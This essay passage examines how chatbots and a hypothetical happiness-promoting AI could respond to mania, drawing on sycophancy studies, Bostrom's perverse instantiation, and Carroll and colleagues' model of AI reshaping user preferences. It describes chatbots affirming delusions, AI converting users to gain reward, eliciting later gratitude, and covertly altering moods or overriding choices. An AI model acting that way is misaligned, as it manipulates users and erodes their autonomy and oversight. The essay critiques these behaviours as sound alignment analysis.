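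Outside tests are rougher. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT touts conspiracies, pretends to communicate with metaphysical entities* reports that the firm Morpheus Systems gave GPT-4o several prompts suggesting psychosis or dangerous delusions, and the model responded affirmatively in 68% of cases. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an analysis of real chats, which found that chatbots frequently reinforced the beliefs of delusional users. Neither result is much evidence of how chatbots respond to someone who is a little too cheerful and has started to sleep less, which is when a warning would be most useful.

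### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, told models not to encourage delusions or mania, and to acknowledge a user's feelings without reinforcing inaccurate or harmful ideas. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The new version treats a user's instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what that user values. The word "ordinarily" matters for someone in an elevated state, because what he asks for tonight may not be what he has valued for years.

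Anthropic sets out similar aims for its chatbot, Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as immediate wishes, and to avoid flattery. It also asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and generally to favor autonomy when a legal activity endangers only the person who chooses it. Anthropic's instructions to Claude have been more specific about symptoms. Versions published in 2025 told it to watch for signs of mania that a user might not have noticed, avoid reinforcing the beliefs involved and share its concerns openly.

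Stopping lithium is legal, and the user bears most of the risk. Under these rules a chatbot should probably discuss the decision with her without congratulating her. It could warn her against stopping suddenly and urge her to talk to whoever prescribed the drug, especially if she complains that it makes her feel dull. This would serve both her autonomy and her well-being if she is calm, but if she is already manic she may disregard the risks, and a chatbot can't reliably tell which state she is in.

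### Treating ordinary joy as a symptom

A chatbot that screened aggressively for mania would wrongly flag many happy people, including some who had just fallen in love or finished a novel. Suppose that 700 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI's estimate implies, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 630 people correctly and 9,993 by mistake, so about 94% of the people it flagged would be neither psychotic nor manic.

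Chatbots could give more accurate warnings if they used what a person has disclosed, but most of the burden would fall on people with a diagnosis. A woman who once mentioned that she has bipolar disorder might announce a promotion and get a question about her sleep. If that happened every time, she would start keeping either her diagnosis or her good news to herself. She could avoid some of this if, while she was well, she told the chatbot which signs she wants it to raise, much as Ruth did with her psychiatrist.

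A chatbot can also respond to the plan without judging the mood. In its research on how people use Claude, Anthropic gives two examples of agreement that may please someone now and harm them later: endorsing a decision to quit a job tomorrow without a plan, and calling an expensive purchase "a great investment in yourself". The user need not be ill in either case, but people do both things when their mood is high. A chatbot can sensibly ask how long the user's savings would last without deciding whether the user is manic, hypomanic or just excited. That question would help a user like Lines less, because his trouble began with a belief about who he was.

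## Could a happiness-promoting AI justify suppressing a pleasure that people value?

A chatbot that asks about a user's savings leaves the decision to him. Suppose instead that a future AI aimed to make people happy and could do so by controlling, for example, their medication, their money or electrodes in their brains. The usual worry is that it would give people pleasure and nothing else.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general problem "perverse instantiation" in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 12*, a reader's guide to the book, this happens when an AI does what people ask, but the best way to satisfy the request is unforeseen and destructive. If people asked an AI to make them smile, it might paralyze their faces into a grin. If its programmers ruled out interfering with facial muscles, it might stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If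 people asked it to make them happy, it might implant electrodes in their pleasure centers and keep them in a permanent "bliss loop", as IEET summarizes the argument. This last example is wireheading, which means producing pleasure directly, separate from whatever else the person values.

The reverse case arises in psychiatry, when someone takes a pleasure away for the patient's own good. An AI pursuing the same aim that Bostrom worried about might do this to Mr. M., who accepted medication in some periods and refused it in others. People would object to the bliss loop partly because they had not agreed to it, and that objection applies equally to an AI that took away their highs.

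### Five things "make him happy" could mean

In *Mild mania and well-being*, Moore, Hope and Fulford recommend mild mania as a real-life test of theories of well-being. Mild mania is also a good test of instructions for an AI. The table applies five possible aims for an AI to Mr. M.'s high and then to grief, which is painful but which many people would not want anyone to remove.

| The AI's aim | Mr. M.'s high | His grief for a friend |
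|---|---|---|
| Pleasure now | Induces it | Removes it at once |
| Pleasure over a lifetime | Suppresses it if this prevents enough depression and no better method exists | Removes it, unless grieving makes him happier later |
| His present wishes | Helps prevent it while he accepts lithium, permits it when he refuses | Leaves it, unless he asks for relief |
| His informed or considered wishes | Depends on which state counts as considered | Probably leaves it |
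| His wishes after the intervention | Induces or suppresses it, whichever earns more approval | Removes it, if he will be glad afterwards |

An AI that maximized only present pleasure would take Mr. M. off lithium whenever he felt dull. It would move him from hypomania to brain electrodes if those felt better. It would praise even his worst play to please him, and it would ignore the depression that might follow in a month. It would try to end a high only if it had turned angry or frightening.

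Maximizing lifetime pleasure is the aim that could justify suppressing a high for the sake of happiness. If lithium is the only tool, whether it does depends on how many weeks of depression the drug prevents. But a powerful AI might be able to remove the depressions and leave the highs, or raise every week to the level of a high, much as Pearce hopes biotechnology will. Suppressing the highs would then be only a temporary measure. Under the same aim, the AI should also change much else about Mr. M, including removing his ambition or all memory of his dead friend if he would be slightly more cheerful without them.

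If the AI follows his present wishes, it avoids such alterations but produces the endless cycle of starting and stopping treatment that Moore, Hope and Fulford objected to. It would also have to do whatever else he asks, such as emptying his savings account.

An AI that follows Mr. M.'s considered wishes needs a rule for when he is considering properly, because he has lived both ways and still alternates. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses people whose moral judgments changed between sessions of a study, some of whom came to rely on fewer of the facts in front of them. One could argue that an AI should discount that change and follow the judgments people made when they deliberated over all the information. This rule depends on whether Mr. M. is considering all the facts, not on whether he is calm. It would discount his wishes during a severe mania in which he no longer took his debts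 into account, but during a mild one only if he was overlooking something. It would also discount some of the wishes of people who are exhausted or newly in love.

The most dangerous aim for the AI is to satisfy the wishes Mr. M. will have after it intervenes. He may well approve of lithium while he is on it and of life without it once he is off, so the AI could earn his approval either way. It could also earn his approval by turning him into a man who is delighted by a daily cup of tea.

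### When an AI can change what people want

Most methods for training AI assume that a person's preferences stay the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person moves between states of mind, each with its own "reward function", a rule that scores everything the AI might do. The AI's actions affect both the world and the person's next state of mind.

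Their simplest example involves a man called Bob. In each round, an AI can leave him alone or show him conspiracy theories. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone turns him back.

| Who is judging | AI leaves him alone | AI shows him conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the AI adds up the scores Bob gives in each round. Over three rounds, leaving him alone earns 30. Showing him conspiracies earns −100 while he still objects and then +100 twice, for a total of 100. So an AI that plans three or more rounds ahead will convert him. If it plans only two rounds ahead, it will leave him alone, because that earns 20 and converting him earns 0. But shortening the AI's planning doesn't solve the problem in general, because an AI that ignores the future has no reason to avoid a high that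 ends in a crash.

Changing the standpoint from which we judge the outcome creates other problems. If we judge the whole period from the standpoint of Bob's final state, the AI should convert him into a conspiracy theorist even if there is only one round. If we use his initial state, the AI would leave him alone, but it would also keep an existing conspiracy theorist as he is and pull him back if he began to doubt.

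Suppose Mr. M. takes Bob's place, with lithium in the first column and no lithium in the second. An AI that adds up his scores as he goes along will take him off lithium, because he is more enthusiastic when he is high. If the +10 and the +100 are swapped, it will keep him on lithium. In both cases the AI follows the stronger feeling, which is a poor way to decide how to treat a condition that makes feelings stronger.

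Carroll and colleagues then give another example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and she does not want her AI personal trainer to bother her. If it nudges her to exercise anyway, she becomes energetic and wants it to nudge her in future, even when she is tired. Many people would favor Bob's original preferences but Diana's changed ones. A formula that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike, so it cannot match both judgments.

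When Mr. M. is off lithium, his doctor may see him as like Bob after the conspiracies, while he may see himself as like Diana after her workout. A model with complete information might distinguish the cases, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could collect all of it in practice. They are probably right, though an AI could still collect some of what matters, such as whether Mr. M. can take a warning about money seriously.

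Always following the preferences a person has in one state does not solve the problem either. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes one, and then he hates it. If the AI still follows the original ambition, it will keep encouraging him. Similarly, if an AI had promised Mr. M. while his mood was elevated that it would get his play finished, it might keep pressing him long after he had gone back on lithium and lost interest.

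The most cautious rule in the paper allows an AI to act only if the result is at least as good as inaction, as judged from every state the person could be in. For Bob and Diana, this leaves only inaction. Mr. M. judges lithium differently in his two states, so the AI would do nothing for him either. But when someone has an illness and the AI does nothing, the illness determines which state the person is in. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with how the person would have changed without the AI. By that definition, treating a mania is influence, because the untreated mania is the natural course of events.

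Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on this model. They accept that AI systems will change what people want, and they propose five limits on how:

- It should not set a person's short-term wants against his deeper values.
- It should not leave him with an outcome he rejects in hindsight.
- It should not shift his preferences too far or too fast.
- It should not make his factual beliefs less accurate.
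- When it is unsure what he wants, it should keep his options open.

To apply the limit on shifting preferences, designers would compare the preferences a person is likely to have with the AI against those he would have under some baseline, then cap both the gap at each moment and the total over time. For Mr. M., the result depends on the baseline. Compared with his untreated life, lithium could exceed the cap, since it turns him from a playwright into an accountant. Compared with ordinary psychiatric care, it may change nothing. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for cases such as addiction, where intervening may protect a person's agency. But choosing a baseline for Mr. M. means deciding which of his lives to treat as normal, which is what the dispute was about. The limit on hindsight has a similar weakness, because it uses his preferences at the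 end of the period, and those depend on when the period ends.

People also have wishes about how their own wishes should change. A self-binding directive states such a wish, which gives an AI a better guide than a comparison between two moods. Carroll and colleagues concede that their model can represent such wishes only indirectly.

### The argument from the clinic

A defender of a happiness-promoting AI could skip the formulas and point to what doctors already do:

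1. Clinicians may sometimes prevent or end a pleasure that a patient values.
2. They may do so if serious harm is foreseeable, the patient cannot weigh the decision or agreed beforehand, nothing gentler would work, the effects are reversible, and someone independent can review the decision.
3. An AI could meet the same conditions.
4. No other difference between a clinician and an AI matters.
5. Therefore an AI may sometimes prevent or end such a pleasure too.

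The fourth premise usually goes unstated, but the argument fails without it.

Doctors end manias that patients enjoy, often with good reason in severe cases. A doctor who sedates a man about to give away his house is trying to prevent his ruin. He loses the pleasure too because the drug cannot remove the danger without it, but she does not have to show that his life will contain more pleasure overall. The case is therefore a much stronger argument for an AI that prevents serious harm than for one that maximizes happiness. Ordinary maintenance treatment is not a precedent for overriding a refusal, because the patient is well and has agreed to it.

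The conditions protect people only if the one about judgment is strict. A man in love might plan to sell his flat and marry someone he met three weeks ago. Serious harm is foreseeable, he is not thinking very clearly, and an AI could delay the sale and later let it go ahead. Yet few people would think a doctor may treat him for being in love. He can still understand a warning about the flat and decide that she is worth the risk, and that ability should protect him from the AI as well.

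Lithium treatment is also less reversible than it seems. A doctor can stop the drug, but stopping suddenly can provoke a mania. And if Mr. M. would have written a play in April without lithium, stopping it in May does not restore that opportunity.

### Could an AI meet the conditions?

An AI might notice a high sooner than a doctor would. Halabi, Alda and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Monitoring for Detecting Hypomanic Symptoms in Bipolar Disorder*, gave 178 Canadian outpatients a ring that recorded their sleep and activity, and followed them for an average of 540 days. The analysis covered the 43 who had at least one period of hypomanic symptoms. Software using the ring's data detected 92% of those periods, compared with 85% for software using the patients' daily ratings of their mood, energy and anxiety. Sleep data alone did about as well as all the ring's data.

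The software recognized highs already under way and did not predict them. Halabi and colleagues also identified the highs from patients' weekly questionnaires. The study therefore cannot show that a ring detects a high the patient fails to report, which is when a doctor would most need the ring.

Most of the software's alarms would probably be false, as with a chatbot that screened for mania. Its published accuracy implies that it wrongly flagged about 12% of ordinary periods. With the same accuracy, in patients who were elevated as rarely as Judd's bipolar II group, it would raise about 12 correct alarms and nearly 120 false ones in every 1,000 weeks.

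Prediction is even harder. *Accuracy of Machine Learning Models in Predicting Clinical Outcomes in Bipolar Disorder* (Tay, Zhang and Sim, 2026) reviewed 40 studies, some with fewer than ten participants. The models for predicting relapse scored from 0.45 to 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These results suggest that prediction may be possible, but they do not justify trusting any particular system.

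Even a perfect detector of hypomania would not show whether someone can weigh a decision. For example, a woman who sleeps four hours a night may still take her debts seriously. An AI could question her about them every evening instead of once a month, but researchers would have to compare its conclusions with careful human assessments before anyone acted on them.

An AI's ability to use gentler methods is a more promising advantage. By the time a doctor sees a manic patient, an antipsychotic may be the mildest treatment that works. An AI that noticed the first short night of sleep could dim the lights at ten, hold an angry email until morning or suggest postponing a purchase. If this kept a hypomania from growing, the patient could keep much of the high and avoid most of the danger. That would be better than anything Carlat could offer the man with the vest, though this is speculative. But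 people use mild measures more readily. A company could dim the lights for a million cheerful customers at almost no cost, and might do so with less thought than a doctor gives to sedating one patient.

Independent review would be difficult to reproduce for an AI. A Dutch judge can examine a patient's directive before an admission, but an AI might make dozens of small interventions in a person's life every day, and human reviewers could check only a sample. A second AI could check them all, but if the same company had trained both, they might well make the same mistakes.

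### What else separates an AI from a doctor?

A doctor with a narrow idea of happiness affects her own patients, who can look for another doctor, but a widely used AI would apply one idea to millions of people at once. It could also change what they regard as normal. If it discouraged unusual exuberance everywhere, people who grew up with it might find ordinary high spirits alarming, and their considered wishes would then seem to justify what the AI was doing. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends Carroll and colleagues' problem from a single user to whole populations whose norms change.

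An AI could also have more power over each person than a psychiatrist does. A psychiatrist can prescribe drugs and sometimes detain a patient, but she does not run his bank account, calendar or messages. A patient who disagrees with her can phone a lawyer. If an AI controlled his phone, it could make the call difficult without forbidding it.

Someone must also answer for mistakes. A patient can sue a doctor, and a tribunal can require the doctor to explain a decision. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks who is owed accountability when a system designed to promote flourishing fails, and whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions should define flourishing. Legislators could make companies liable for what their systems do, but it would still matter who chose the AI's idea of a good life. If a company chose it, the company could have the AI suppress highs because calm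 customers renew their subscriptions.

The most serious difference is that developers could train an AI to elicit its users' later approval. Lithium may help to produce the gratitude that patients later express, but doctors do not keep adjusting the drug until patients thank them. Carroll and colleagues compare the usual method of training chatbots on human ratings to judging everything that came before from a person's final state. An AI trained this way on its users' later gratitude would learn whatever produces gratitude, whether or not it had helped them, so their thanks would be much weaker evidence than a patient's. Developers could reduce the problem by judging the AI against standards that people set before it intervened, and by keeping later approval out of its training.

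Accountability is the only one of these differences with a fairly familiar legal remedy. The argument from the clinic therefore gives some support to an AI that helps prevent serious harm under human supervision, but almost none to an AI that decides for itself which pleasures people would be happier without.

### From a warning to an override

How much justification an AI needs depends on what it does about the high. A warning needs very little. If Ruth's AI tells her that she has slept four hours a night for the last three nights, and that her last manic episode began the same way, it gives her facts she is free to ignore. Even if nine out of ten warnings were false alarms, they would do little more than irritate her, provided she could turn them off.

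Advice goes further, because an AI that tells Mr. M. not to resign this week is assuming something about what is good for him. It should give its reason so that he can dispute it, and it should accept his answer. Repeating the advice twice can be helpful, as it would be from a friend, but repeating it forty times a day in slightly different words puts pressure on him.

A person's own advance request can justify much firmer action. People already use software this way to limit their time on their phones. *SwitchTube* (2026) describes a "commitment interface", in which a user sets a limit while she is thinking carefully and the program enforces it when she would rather keep watching. The limit may not hold if she can tap "Ignore Limit", as Ruth would immediately do when elated. But if Ruth had no way to override it, a false alarm could lock her out of her own money while she was calm. She could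 instead ask for a two-day delay on large transfers and name a friend who could lift it.

A short delay of this kind is like the notice period on a savings account, which a bank enforces without assessing the customer's capacity. For compulsory treatment, by contrast, the model in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* lets doctors enforce a self-binding directive only if an assessment at the time finds that the patient lacks capacity. An AI could store the directive, detect the triggers and call the team, but people should still carry out the assessment and a court should still authorize the treatment.

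Without an advance request, an AI has to justify acting against a patient's refusal by his incapacity and the danger he is in. Calling an ambulance for a man about to walk onto a motorway could meet that standard, and would leave the next decision to people who can examine him. Ending his high would go much further than the emergency required. If he can weigh the decision, the prospect of a happier year is not a good enough reason for an AI to override him, just as it would not be for a doctor.

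An AI might also suppress a high without telling the person. The precedent in psychiatry is covert medication, such as a drug hidden in food. *The Noncompliant Patient in Psychiatry* reports that a writer named Singh would not hesitate to sign an advance directive allowing others to medicate him covertly if the need arose. Someone could similarly permit an AI to choose duller music, answer more slowly or hide advertisements when his mood began to rise. Without that permission, the mildness of these measures is a poor reason to hide them. A patient who finds a pill in his food can complain to a court, but someone whose AI has secretly made his evenings duller may think he has lost interest in things and not realize that the AI is responsible.
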